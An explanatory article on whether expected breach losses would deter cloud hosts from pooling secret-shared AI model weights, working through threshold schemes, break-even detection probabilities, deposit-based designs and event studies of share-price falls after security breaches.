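# Whether breach losses would deter cloud providers from leaking AI model weights together

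## Splitting model weights between hosts and the risk that they collude

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with all of them and suitable hardware can run the model. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, a developer can isolate the weights as a single digital object and keep them on secured servers, whereas the know-how that goes into a model spreads through code, documents and conversations.

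Serving a large model to many users takes many specialised chips, which developers often rent from cloud companies. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) give scale, easy access and low cost as the reasons a model's owner (a hospital, in their example) has a cloud company run it. A company that stores a developer's weights or computes on them is called a host. Without special precautions, a host can read those weights.

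A leak of weights is also permanent. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. The developer can't disable leaked weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. A court can order a company to delete its copy and still not know whether another exists. About all the developer can do is train a better model and wait for the leaked one to go out of date.

One precaution is to divide the weights among several hosts so that no single host can read them. This fails if enough of the hosts secretly combine their parts. Cloud and software companies have lost market value and customers, paid fines and settled lawsuits after security breaches. Would expecting losses on that scale deter hosts from colluding?

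### How secret sharing hides a weight

The developer divides the weights between hosts using secret sharing. For example, to split a weight of 7 between two hosts, the developer draws a random number r, sends r to the first host and sends 7 − r to the second. The two numbers add up to 7 whatever r is.

Each number is useless alone only if the arithmetic wraps around, like hours on a clock. *Hiding in the Clouds and Building a Stealth Communication Network* (2019) describes this two-server version, in which each part alone is a random number. Suppose the count returns to 0 after 99, the weight is 7, and r is 58. The second host's number is 7 − 58 = −51, which becomes 49 once the developer adds 100. Together the hosts hold 58 + 49 = 107, which wraps to 7. The first host was just as likely to see 58 if the weight was 3 or 90, so it learns nothing about the weight, and neither does the second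 host from its 49. Without the wrap-around, a host could learn a little about the weight. For example, if r is never negative and the second host receives 5, it knows that the weight is at least 5.

The hosts can also compute on these numbers without combining them. Suppose the model has to multiply its weight by an input of 3. The first host computes 3 × 58 = 174, which wraps to 74, and the second computes 3 × 49 = 147, which wraps to 47. The user adds the two results to get 121, which wraps to 21, the correct value of 3 × 7. Neither host has seen the 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and scale fractions up to integers first.

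Multiplying or comparing two hidden numbers is harder because the hosts have to exchange masked messages. Every layer of a language model involves such steps, and these exchanges account for most of the method's overhead.

Repeating the procedure for every weight in the model gives each host a long list of random-looking numbers, which is its weight share.

With more than two hosts, the developer can choose how many of them it takes to rebuild the weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes both common options. Additive sharing, used in the example above, requires every host's part, while Shamir's scheme, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, lets a smaller group rebuild the weights. To let any two of three hosts recover the weight 7, the developer makes 7 the height at position 0 of a straight line with a random slope. If the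 slope is 3 and the count now wraps at 11, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5, and each host gets one. Two points determine a line, so any two hosts can trace it back to 7. One host alone learns nothing about the weight, because its point lies on a possible line from every starting height.

The threshold, t, is the smallest number of hosts that can rebuild the weights together, and a scheme with n hosts is called t of n. Some cryptographers instead use t for the largest number of parties that learn nothing, which is one lower. For thresholds above two, a curve with more bends replaces the line.

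A high threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes the system more fragile. With a threshold of 5 of 5, an outage at one host leaves the developer unable to rebuild its own weights. With 3 of 5, the developer can lose two hosts and still rebuild the weights, but three colluding hosts can steal the model. The developer may also have little choice in how many hosts it uses. *Hiding in the Clouds* concedes that a user may not find more than two providers, and probably few companies have enough chips for a large AI model.

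### The assumption that hosts do not collude

The measures above protect the weights against fewer than t hosts, but not against t or more. Designers of these systems therefore assume that the hosts will not collude, meaning that no group of t or more will secretly combine their weight shares against the developer's instructions.

Papers tend to justify only briefly the assumption that hosts won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search on two servers, relies on a 2011 list of reasons by Microsoft researchers: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or against the parties' business interests. Li and Zhang propose using two independent cloud companies, such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and consider collusion between them unlikely in practice. Both positions are reasonable for large companies with a lot to lose, but neither includes an estimate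 of what the companies would lose or gain by colluding.

In *MORSE*, a two-server scheme for computing on a customer's data, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that if one cloud company reveals its part to the other, it gives a competitor evidence of wrongdoing. The competitor can then invoke privacy law against it and take over its customers. They conclude that neither company makes the first move because each foresees this.

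This deterrent works best against a host that hands over its part of the weights and gets nothing in return. It is less convincing when two hosts exchange parts simultaneously, because each then has evidence against the other but can't use it without explaining how it got it. A host that reports its partner also gives up whatever it hoped to do with the model. Whether it would gain more by reporting depends on how much the model is worth and how much it would earn from a competitor's disgrace. Deng and colleagues don't estimate either amount.

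Better cryptography cannot make collusion impossible. In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues give the example of a cryptocurrency owner who splits a signing key among several servers so that they can approve payments for her. If enough of those servers collude, they can rebuild the key and spend her money. They can do this over outside channels that nobody observes, using the same calculations as an authorised group. The scheme determines which groups of hosts can rebuild the secret, but it cannot check whether a group has permission to do so.

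Collusion may also leave no trace. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) observe that when several parties run a cryptographic system, open misbehaviour can reveal the culprit, but a quiet leak of information is "often impossible to detect".

Both groups of cryptographers therefore turn to incentives. They design schemes in which a colluder can prove that collusion took place, so that someone can be penalized. Bormet and colleagues' guarantees hold only if there is no large coalition of parties who trust one another, and Gong and colleagues call the situation hopeless once t parties are malicious and indifferent to penalties. That leaves hosts that respond to money, whose decision to collude depends on whether their joint gain from the rebuilt weights exceeds the loss they should expect from being caught.

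### How practical the method is for large models

As of 2026, nobody can run a leading AI model this way at a useful speed. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and related models under cryptographic protection in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest standard model they recorded has 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). That result dates from 2024, and they had found nothing larger when they stopped collecting data in July 2026, though the largest public models had more than a trillion parameters by then. The 13 billion figure excludes a few larger systems that activate only a fraction of the model for each token or encrypt only part of it.

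PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, is the closest match to several hosts holding shares of the weights. According to Das and colleagues, it takes 164 seconds to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model over a fast local network. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for the same system. The figures probably differ because Das and colleagues leave out the time spent processing the prompt. They scale up the 164-second figure to project about 27 minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.6 hours for a 405-billion-parameter model. At 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

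These times are extrapolated from one measured size, so the exact minutes are unreliable, but an error of two or three times in either direction would not change the conclusion. The fastest approach in the review would take about two minutes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. That figure excludes roughly 1.4 terabytes of key material that a trusted dealer has to prepare and send beforehand. Newer work has brought moderate gains. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a two-server system that is 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best of its kind. Its default setting treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input, so the result is weak evidence of how much hiding the weights would slow a model down.

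Some ways of disguising the weights, such as shuffling them, take less computation than encryption. But Das and colleagues note that attackers have recovered weights from shuffled models without needing collusion.

For now, secure enclaves are a more realistic way to protect a running model than splitting its weights between hosts. An enclave is an isolated area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's administrator. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls enclaves "the only pragmatic solution" currently available. With an enclave, the developer needs only one host, and has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of trusting several hosts not to collude. Splitting can also be combined with enclaves. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal spreads its key-recovery system over enclaves from different hardware platforms so that it does not have to rely on one manufacturer.

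A developer can split a file of weights between two hosts using one random number and one subtraction per weight. Each share takes up about as much disk space as the original file, or a few times more. A developer could store its backups this way today, so the risk of collusion is already relevant to stored weights. For running models, it will become relevant only if computing on split weights gets much faster, which may or may not happen.

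Running a 70-billion-parameter model without rebuilding it takes minutes per token, but rebuilding it is easy for hosts that collude. At eight bytes per number, one share of the model's weights is 560 gigabytes, which a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link carries in about eight minutes. The hosts then do one addition per weight to get a model that runs at full speed.

### The lack of direct cases

There is no publicly known case of hosts pooling their weight shares, but this is only weak evidence that hosts would refuse. Given the speeds above, few hosts can be holding weight shares of a valuable model, and hosts that colluded successfully would have good reason to hide it.

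Few cases of weight theft of any kind are known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story by Alexandra Alper. The story covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent in autumn 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. Alper distinguished weight theft from extraction, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of extraction, but it requires no access to weights and no help from a host.

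Khanna's request concerns hostile outsiders. Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had sent letters about a different risk in April 2026. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that the identical letters went to AI developers and large cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and concerned employees who might pass technology to China. In the text from Banks's office (2026), the senators ask how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access. Only collusion by a host as a company is at issue here. Such a host weighs the value of a model against its own market value, customers and legal exposure, while an employee who smuggles out a weight share risks a career and perhaps a prison term for a bribe.

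There is no colluding host to study, so any estimate of what one would lose has to come from other breaches. Many cloud and software companies have lost customer records or let intruders into the systems of businesses that relied on them, and the reactions of investors, customers and courts are on record. But most of these companies were victims of an attack, while a colluding host would have leaked the weights on purpose.

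## When collusion pays: the quantities to estimate

Deng and colleagues rely on the threat that a rival will report a colluding host. That threat deters a host only if legal penalties and lost customers would cost the host more than it would gain from the model, and if the host expects the rival to report it.

How much a host would lose from a breach depends on its sources of income and how easily its customers can leave. A company that earns most of its money from hosting could lose a lot if its customers can leave at short notice, while one whose customers have built their software around its services might keep nearly all of them. A small host could gain more from a leading model than the whole company is worth.

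The threat also assumes that detection is close to certain, but even a partner that reports may struggle to prove its case. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a server could make up the transcript of any conversation with its partner, so the partner can deny that the conversation took place. A weight share is better evidence than a transcript because only the developer and one host should have it, but the accused host can still claim that an intruder stole it.

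### The break-even detection probability

Whether collusion pays depends on three quantities:

- The leak value, V, is what the colluding hosts together gain from the rebuilt weights, in dollars. The developer's own loss may be much larger or smaller.
- The loss if caught, L, is the fall in one host's value if its collusion becomes known, legal costs included.
- The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the collusion and pins it on the hosts that took part.

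A host's expected loss from colluding is p × L, where p is the probability of incurring the loss L. If L is $10 billion and p is 30%, the expected loss is $3 billion. A risk-neutral host, which cares only about the average outcome, should refuse any gain smaller than that. A more cautious host would also refuse somewhat larger gains.

Checking each host separately is not enough, because hosts can pay each other. A host with little to lose can give up part of its gain to win over a partner with more to lose. If such payments are possible, what counts is the group's total gain and total expected loss. Collusion does not pay when

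V < p × ΣL,

where ΣL is the sum of the members' losses if caught. Dividing V by ΣL gives the break-even detection probability, p*. If the real chance of detection is above p*, no way of dividing the gain leaves every member better off. If it is below p*, at least one way does. A p* above 100% means that the hosts would profit even if they were certain to be found out.

Suppose that five hosts hold weight shares and that any three can rebuild the model, which is worth $6 billion to whichever group does so. If caught, the hosts would lose $30 billion, $20 billion, $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion (all invented figures). The three with the least to lose would lose $10 billion in total, so p* is 6/10, or 60%.

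If the real chance of detection is 50%, those three expect to lose $3 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.5 billion. An equal split of the $6 billion gain gives each of them $2 billion, which is less than the largest expects to lose. But the other two can afford to give it part of their shares, and a split of $3.3 billion, $1.8 billion and $0.9 billion gives each of the three more than it expects to lose. If the chance of detection is 70%, their expected losses total $7 billion, and no split of the $6 billion can cover that.

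The level of protection depends on the group of hosts with the least to lose, however large the other hosts are. In this example, the two largest hosts add no protection at a threshold of three, because the three smaller hosts can rebuild the model without them. The table gives p* for the same five hosts at other thresholds.

| Hosts needed to rebuild the weights | Combined loss of the cheapest group | p* |
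|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | $4 billion | 150% |
| 3 of 5 | $10 billion | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | $30 billion | 20% |
| 5 of 5 | $60 billion | 10% |

The developer can also keep the threshold at three and replace the smallest host with one that would lose $20 billion. The smallest combined loss for any three hosts would then be $29 billion, and p* would fall from 60% to about 21%. Adding a sixth large host without raising the threshold would not change either figure.

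For simplicity, the calculation uses the same V for every group, although a large cloud company with spare chips and many customers could probably earn more from a stolen model than a small one could. Where V differs, the group to worry about is the one with the highest ratio of V to ΣL, which may not be the group with the smallest losses. The calculation also assigns all members the same chance of being blamed. If investigators can attribute the leak to one host more easily than to another, each host's loss needs its own probability of blame.

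The hosts must also be independent companies. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019), a paper on keys split among several parties, distinguishes participants from the entities that control them, since one entity may control several participants. A developer that places three weight shares with three subsidiaries of one company has in effect given them to a single host.

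Finally, the formula assumes that the hosts keep their gain even if someone discovers the collusion. That is a reasonable starting point for weights, since a host may have used or sold them long before anyone notices. If discovery always wiped out the gain, the hosts would receive V only when they escaped detection. The break-even probability would then be V / (V + ΣL), or 37.5% instead of 60% for the three cheapest hosts. The true figure probably lies between the two and depends on how soon someone discovers the collusion.

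### Counting each loss once, up to what the host is worth

Adding the fall in the share price to the fine, the lawsuits, the repair costs and the lost customers overestimates L. When investors learn of a breach, they lower the share price by the total they expect it to cost the company, so the fall already includes their forecast of the other items.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses $600 million of its value on news of a breach. Over the next two years it pays $200 million in fines, damages and repairs, and loses customers who would have brought in $250 million in profit. If investors foresaw all this, the $600 million drop already includes both amounts, so L is $600 million. Adding all three would give $1.05 billion and count $450 million twice. Subtracting the fines, damages and repairs from the drop leaves a reputational loss of $400 million, which includes the $250 million in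 lost profit.

Investors can be wrong. If the fine is far larger than they expected, the share price should fall again when the regulator announces it, and that second fall belongs in L. If they overreact at first, the price should recover. Adding up the separate costs is the only option for an unlisted company. For a listed one, that sum is a useful check on the share-price figure, but the two should never be added together.

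A host also cannot lose more than it is worth, because a court cannot normally make a limited company's shareholders pay debts that the company cannot. L is therefore the smaller of the estimated loss and the host's value before the collusion. For example, a $10 billion damages clause deters a $1 billion company little more than a $1 billion clause would.

Suppose the smallest of the five hosts in the example is worth $1 billion and signs such a clause. It still has only $1 billion to lose, so p* stays at 60%, even though the clause nominally raises the combined loss of the cheapest three from $10 billion to $19 billion, which would lower p* to about 32%. Creditors can also take the gain from the model if it is still inside the company when the claims arrive, so this limit applies fully only once the owners have moved the gain elsewhere.

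For any group, p* is therefore at least V divided by the combined value of its members, and no fine or contract can lower that minimum. If a model is worth more to the group than its members' combined value, p* is above 100%.

The same limit applies in the cryptographers' systems, where participants pay deposits in advance. Gong and colleagues note that a server that leaves the service can lose no more than its deposit. Yakira and colleagues observe that once a participant has lost its deposit, the system cannot penalize it further. A host close to bankruptcy is in much the same position. It may have had plenty to lose when the developer chose it and very little two years later, so a developer that relies on L has to keep checking it.

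### Designs that use deposits

Three of these cryptography papers set payments and penalties so that collusion is unprofitable. The designer of such a scheme can choose the penalty, but a developer that relies on a host's reputation cannot choose how much the host would lose by colluding.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client who gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The companies could save money by skipping the work and agreeing on a wrong answer. To prevent this, each pays a deposit, and a trusted arbiter redoes the computation if the answers differ. If only one company cheated, the honest one receives the cheater's deposit minus the arbiter's fee. The deposit must exceed the cost of the computation plus that fee.

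Suppose, using invented numbers, that the job pays each company 12 and costs 10 to compute, and that the arbiter charges 30. The deposit must then be above 40, say 50. If one company sends the agreed wrong answer, its partner earns 12 by doing the same, but 12 − 10 + 50 − 30 = 22 by sending the right answer. Each company therefore expects the other to betray it, so neither cheats.

But Dong and colleagues then show that the companies can get around the scheme by signing a secret contract that runs automatically on a blockchain. Under this contract, the ringleader pays its partner a bribe, and a traitor forfeits a further deposit. With a bribe of 5 and a further deposit of 70, collusion is profitable again, because going along earns the partner 17, while betrayal leaves it 48 worse off than if it had never taken the job. Distrust between hosts will not protect the developer if the hosts can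 bind each other to a deal, which is a good reason to compare V with the group's combined losses.

The client counters by offering immunity and a reward to the first company that reports such a deal. The partner can then pretend to collude, keep the bribe, and end up with 27. A company that expects its partner to do this will not propose collusion.

The scheme depends on the arbiter catching a wrong answer by repeating the computation. Leaking weights does not produce a wrong answer, and Dong and colleagues leave secrecy out of their analysis. They also leave out legal fines and bribes from outsiders, but suggest raising the deposit if a company could earn something extra by cheating. For model weights, a payment from an outside buyer could make up most of V.

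Yakira and colleagues do cover secrets. Their main example is a lottery in which many participants jointly produce the winning number and could cheat by producing it early. Each participant pays a deposit. Anyone who proves that collusion took place receives a reward out of the deposits, and everyone else loses theirs, including innocent participants, because the proof (the rebuilt secret, for instance) does not show who rebuilt it.

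For a threshold of t, the paper's rule is that the secret must be worth less than (t − 2)/2 deposits. (The t in the paper is one lower.) In the lottery, 250 participants each deposit 10,000, and 226 of them are needed to produce the number. The secret must therefore be worth less than 1.12 million, just above the 1 million raised from ticket sales. Cheating is then unprofitable as long as no single entity controls 113 or more participants.

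The rule requires very large deposits when there are only a few hosts. With a threshold of three out of five hosts, the secret must be worth less than half a deposit, so protecting a $6 billion model would take more than $12 billion from each host. With a threshold of two, the limit is zero, and the rule guarantees nothing however large the deposits are. The rule is a sufficient condition, so smaller deposits may work, particularly if the colluders can't hold each other to an agreement. Even so, a cloud company is unlikely to put up billions of dollars that it could lose through its competitors' misconduct.

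Gong and colleagues come closest to the case of split weights. (Gong and Kate also worked on the paper about stolen signing keys.) In their system, a user looks up an entry in a database held by several servers, and no server learns which entry it was unless the servers collude. They argue that their analysis also applies to secrets split so that every part is needed, as in additive sharing. For a single lookup, collusion does not pay if

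service fee + (k − 1)/k × penalty > V,

where k is the number of servers that answer the lookup and V is what the secret is worth to each of them. The first colluder to report escapes the penalty, so all of them rush to report. Each has a one-in-k chance of being first and otherwise pays. The fraction (k − 1)/k is therefore a detection probability, and it is 50% for two servers. One of their sample solutions has a secret worth 100, a fee of 1 and a penalty of 200, which gives 1 + 100 = 101 and just meets the condition.

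Gong and colleagues assume that every colluder gains the full value of the secret, while Yakira and colleagues divide it among them. Model weights could fall anywhere between these cases. Two hosts can each run a full copy, but competition will push down the price if both sell access to the same model. Ignoring the fee, the penalty for each host must be above $6 billion if the two gain $6 billion together and split it equally, but above $12 billion if each gains $6 billion. Defining V as the joint gain avoids the ambiguity, provided that the estimate of V accounts for this competition.

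Rewards for reporting collusion work less well when the same servers are repeatedly chosen together, because colluders may keep quiet in order to collude again. The reward then has to outweigh their future gains. With 10,000 servers to choose from, the same two are rarely chosen together, and Gong and colleagues find that a reward of only about 1 is enough for a secret worth 100. With only two servers, their formula would give a reward of 9,900. Hosting weights differs somewhat from repeated lookups because one successful collusion exposes the whole model. But a developer that sends each new version to the same few hosts would face a milder form of the problem.

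The rewards also fail against servers that trust each other completely and never report. With two hosts, one such relationship is enough to lower the detection probability from 50% to the chance that outsiders detect the collusion without the colluders' help.

None of the four papers bases its figures on a company's actual losses, at least in the main text. Deng and colleagues give no amounts. Dong and colleagues derive their deposit from computing costs and the arbiter's fee, Yakira and colleagues make up a lottery, and Gong and colleagues let the designer decide how valuable a secret the system should protect. Not using actual losses is reasonable for systems that can demand deposits, but Dong and colleagues concede that a cloud company with many clients would need a large cash reserve to pay them all. They leave the effects of reputation and long-term profit to future work. Without deposits,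 those effects and legal liability would have to deter collusion.

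## What share prices show after security breaches

Without deposits, a developer has to estimate L, the provider's loss if caught, from what breaches have cost other companies. For listed companies, the most direct evidence is how far their shares fell when a breach became public. The drops described below probably underestimate L, because investors may react more harshly to deliberate misconduct than to a hack.

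### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to breaches. In an event study, a researcher estimates how a company's share price would have moved without the news and subtracts that from the actual movement. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018), a paper on attacks that flood a company's servers with traffic, describes the usual procedure.

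The researcher begins by measuring how closely the company's shares normally follow the market. The simplest version, the market model, is

R = α + β × M + e

where R is the day's return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and e is whatever the market does not explain. With a β of 1.2, the shares tend to fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. The α is the average daily drift of the shares when the market is flat.

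Researchers estimate α and β by fitting the equation to a period of ordinary trading, called the estimation window. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) uses windows of three, four and five months that end 30 days before the breach becomes public, so that early rumours don't affect the estimates.

The abnormal return for each day around the news is the actual return minus the expected one:

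AR = R − (α + β × M)

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the event window, which is often three days centred on the announcement. In an invented example, a company with an α of 0.02% and a β of 1.2 announces a breach during a bad week for the market.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.5% | −0.58% | −0.78% | −0.20% |
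| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.18% | −4.18% | −3.00% |
| After | +0.5% | +0.62% | +0.12% | −0.50% |

The shares fell by about 4.8% in total, but the market accounts for 1.1 points of that. The CAR is −3.7%, or a loss of $370 million for a company worth $10 billion.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain a movement of that size. Suppose the unexplained part of the return has a standard deviation of 1.5% on ordinary days. Random daily movements partly cancel out, so over three days the standard deviation grows by the square root of three, to 2.6%. Dividing the CAR by this gives a t-statistic of −3.7/2.6 = −1.4. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if t is beyond about ±1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. The fall in the example isn't significant, since movements at least that large occur in about one three-day period out of six. The data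 are compatible with anything from a loss of $880 million to a gain of $140 million.

A single company's CAR is therefore weak evidence, so researchers average over many incidents. With 100 such incidents and an average CAR of −0.8%, the standard deviation of the average is 0.26%, and t is −3.1. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that shares are no more volatile than usual when a breach becomes public. If the news doubles the volatility, t falls to −1.5 and the same average is no longer statistically significant.

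A share price also reacts only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. If they thought a breach was likely, the price already reflected some of its cost, so the fall understates the total. This matters less for collusion, which investors in a large cloud company presumably don't expect at all.

### Average falls of around 1%

Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou were the first to apply the method to cyberattacks, in 2003, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues). In a small sample of 43 incidents, they found clear share price falls when intruders had reached confidential data and no significant fall otherwise. Leaked weights are confidential data, although they belong to one business customer rather than millions of consumers.

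Later studies found a smaller or less certain effect. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) studied 258 incidents and found significant falls in share prices for breaches before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not for those after. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) measured an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −0.77%. They also found lower credit ratings or slower sales growth after breaches, which they took as signs of a damaged reputation.

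Maréchal and colleagues then tested such averages more strictly. They narrowed more than 106,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2022 down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies, each worth at least $300 million. They used the three-factor model, which accounts for the market return as well as the differences in return between small and large companies and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to the company's book value.

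The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over three days was between −0.74% and −0.84%, depending on the sample and the estimation method, which is almost exactly what Kamiya and colleagues had found. The falls were significant at the 10% level or better with ordinary standard errors, but not after corrections for shared movements between companies and for extra volatility around the news (t-statistics between −0.7 and −1.2).

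Most of the change came from correcting for the extra volatility. In a subset of 126 incidents, correcting only for shared movements left t between −1.8 and −2.1, close to the usual threshold for significance. Adding the volatility correction brought it to between −1.0 and −1.2. This is the problem in the invented example above, where the average stays the same but we can no longer be confident in it.

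The best estimate is still that share prices fall by about 0.8% after a breach. If the average is −0.78% and t is −1.03, the plausible range runs roughly from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 0.7%, so the result doesn't show that breaches cost shareholders nothing. A developer estimating L needs the likely size of the loss more than a test of whether it differs from zero, and 0.8% is a better guess than zero.

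Data breaches stood out among the 11 types of incident that Maréchal and colleagues compared, with share prices falling by about 1.3% on average. The fall was significant at the 10% level with one estimation method and at the 5% level with the other, though they do not say whether these tests include the corrections. The result could be a fluke, because if none of the 11 types had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level. But Campbell and colleagues had already singled out breaches of confidential data in 2003, which makes a fluke less likely.

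Hosts are technology companies, so a rough estimate for them is the sum of the coefficients for a data breach, for the technology sector and for the combination of the two. That sum is a fall of 1.5% with one method and 1.8% with the other. None of the three coefficients is statistically significant by itself.

In dollars, the average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, but the median was $105 million. The gap comes from the sizes of the companies. A fall of 1.3% is $1.9 billion for a company worth $146 billion and $105 million for one worth $8 billion. Using $1.9 billion as the loss for every host would be a mistake. A percentage is a little better for estimating losses at hosts of other sizes, if large and small companies fall by similar percentages, which is disputed.

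### Larger estimates

Other researchers have measured share price falls of 2%, 3% and 5%. These figures differ mostly because the researchers chose different incidents, followed the shares for different lengths of time, and compared them with different benchmarks.

Tosun began with 267 attacks on listed US companies between 2004 and 2019 and kept 58. He excluded accidental leaks, lost data and fraud, and counted only the first public report of each confirmed breach. The companies were large, with average assets of $66.7 billion. Their average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was about −1.9%, across windows of three to seven days and several models of expected returns. Compared with the shares of 111 similar companies in the same industries, their shares lost about 2% by the day after the disclosure and about 1.6% over slightly longer windows. Maréchal and colleagues' sample includes minor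 incidents such as a hijacked Twitter account, so Tosun's sample of confirmed hacks that made the news should show a larger fall.

Tosun found no effect on the companies' market value after one, three or five years, and suggests that investors revise their first impression. But 58 companies are too few to rule out a small lasting loss. If a share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.5%, its unexplained movement over a year has one of about 24%. The average over 58 companies then has a standard deviation of about 3%, so a permanent loss of 2% would be indistinguishable from noise.

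Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important, under Item 1.05 of a public filing called Form 8-K. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) collected 54 such filings from 36 companies. The shares fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it.

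Companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%. That gap is large enough to matter for a developer choosing hosts, but the method has three weaknesses:

- Block measured raw returns without subtracting the market's movement. In the invented example, that alone would have turned a 3.7% fall into one of 4.8%.
- He sorted companies by their value when he collected the data, after the filings. A company that shrank after its breach was more likely to land in the small group, which exaggerates the difference.
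- He treated the 54 filings as separate incidents. Companies have to amend a filing when they learn more, so some of the 54 are probably updates on an earlier attack.

The small companies' fall is too large for these problems to explain it away completely. Its exact size deserves little trust.

The largest of these averages comes from Clare and Coggeshall's *Discerning Cyber Risk*, a 2026 report from ISS, which advises institutional investors. The report covers 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people, at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. It compares these companies' average return with the average of all companies in the index. After one trading day, the affected companies were only 0.13% ahead. They were 0.83% behind after 51 days, 2.59% after 101, 1.59% after 151 and 4.86% after 251, when the gap peaked.

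A gap that opens over a year is hard to attribute to a breach. Clare and Coggeshall did not adjust for a company's β or size, and they report no significance test. If a typical share differs from the index by 35% over a year, the average over 176 companies has a standard deviation of 2.6%, so the peak gap of 4.86% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The actual noise was greater because the share prices ended in December 2024, so the 251-day figure excludes incidents from that year and averages fewer companies. The results by sector also fluctuate. Health care companies were 8.2% behind after 201 days but only 2.1% behind after 299.

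ISS also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a Cyber Risk Score, which ISS-Corporate's *Cyber Risk* page presents as a tool for both investors and companies. Clare and Coggeshall recommend the score in their conclusion. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the missing tests. One academic study points in the same direction. According to Maréchal and colleagues, Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that companies were 3.5% behind a year after a data breach.

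| Study | Incidents | Period measured | Subtracted from the return | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maréchal and colleagues, all types | 167 | 3 days | Three-factor model | −0.7% |
| Maréchal and colleagues, data breaches | Part of the 167 | 3 days | Three-factor model | −1.3% |
| Tosun | 58 | 3 to 7 days | Three-, four- and five-factor models | −1.9% |
| Block | 54 filings | Day before to 5 days after | Nothing | −3.1% |
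| Clare and Coggeshall | 176 | 251 days | Average of the index | −4.9% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A fair estimate is that a serious data breach at a large listed company lowers its share price by 1% to 2% in the first few days. Further losses may build up over the following year, but the evidence for them is weak.

### What company accounts add

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) therefore examines what companies later reported in their accounts. It matches 338 cyber incidents at listed US companies with 338 comparison cases, each a company in the same industry with similar size and profitability that had not suffered the attack. It follows both groups from four quarters before the incident to four quarters after it.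 If the two groups moved in parallel before the incident, a gap that opened afterwards is probably an effect of it.

The sample contained 178 data breaches and 139 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's systems and demand payment. After data breaches, total liabilities were about 13% higher by the third quarter than expected from the comparison. A company that owed $2 billion beforehand would owe about $258 million more. Operating income, the profit from normal business before interest and tax, showed no lasting fall and was higher in the second quarter. After ransomware attacks, liabilities did not clearly rise, but operating income was lower in the third and fourth quarters.

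A colluding host would look more like the data-breach group, because its systems would keep running and it would keep billing customers. The results suggest that a breach alone does little damage to such a host's profits from normal business within a year.

It is unclear whether the companies ended up poorer, because their liabilities rose by 13% but their assets also rose, by about 7%, as they spent on equipment and repairs. A company with the sample's median assets and liabilities would have owed about $330 million more and owned about $390 million more. With the sample's averages, which a few very large companies dominate, liabilities would have risen by more dollars than assets.

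The $258 million increase is also surprisingly large. Romanosky (2016) studied more than 12,000 cyber incidents and put the average cost at $6 million and the median at $170,000. The companies Mutallimov and colleagues studied are much larger than most, but part of the increase probably paid for upgrades the companies would have needed anyway, or for growth that happened to follow the breach.

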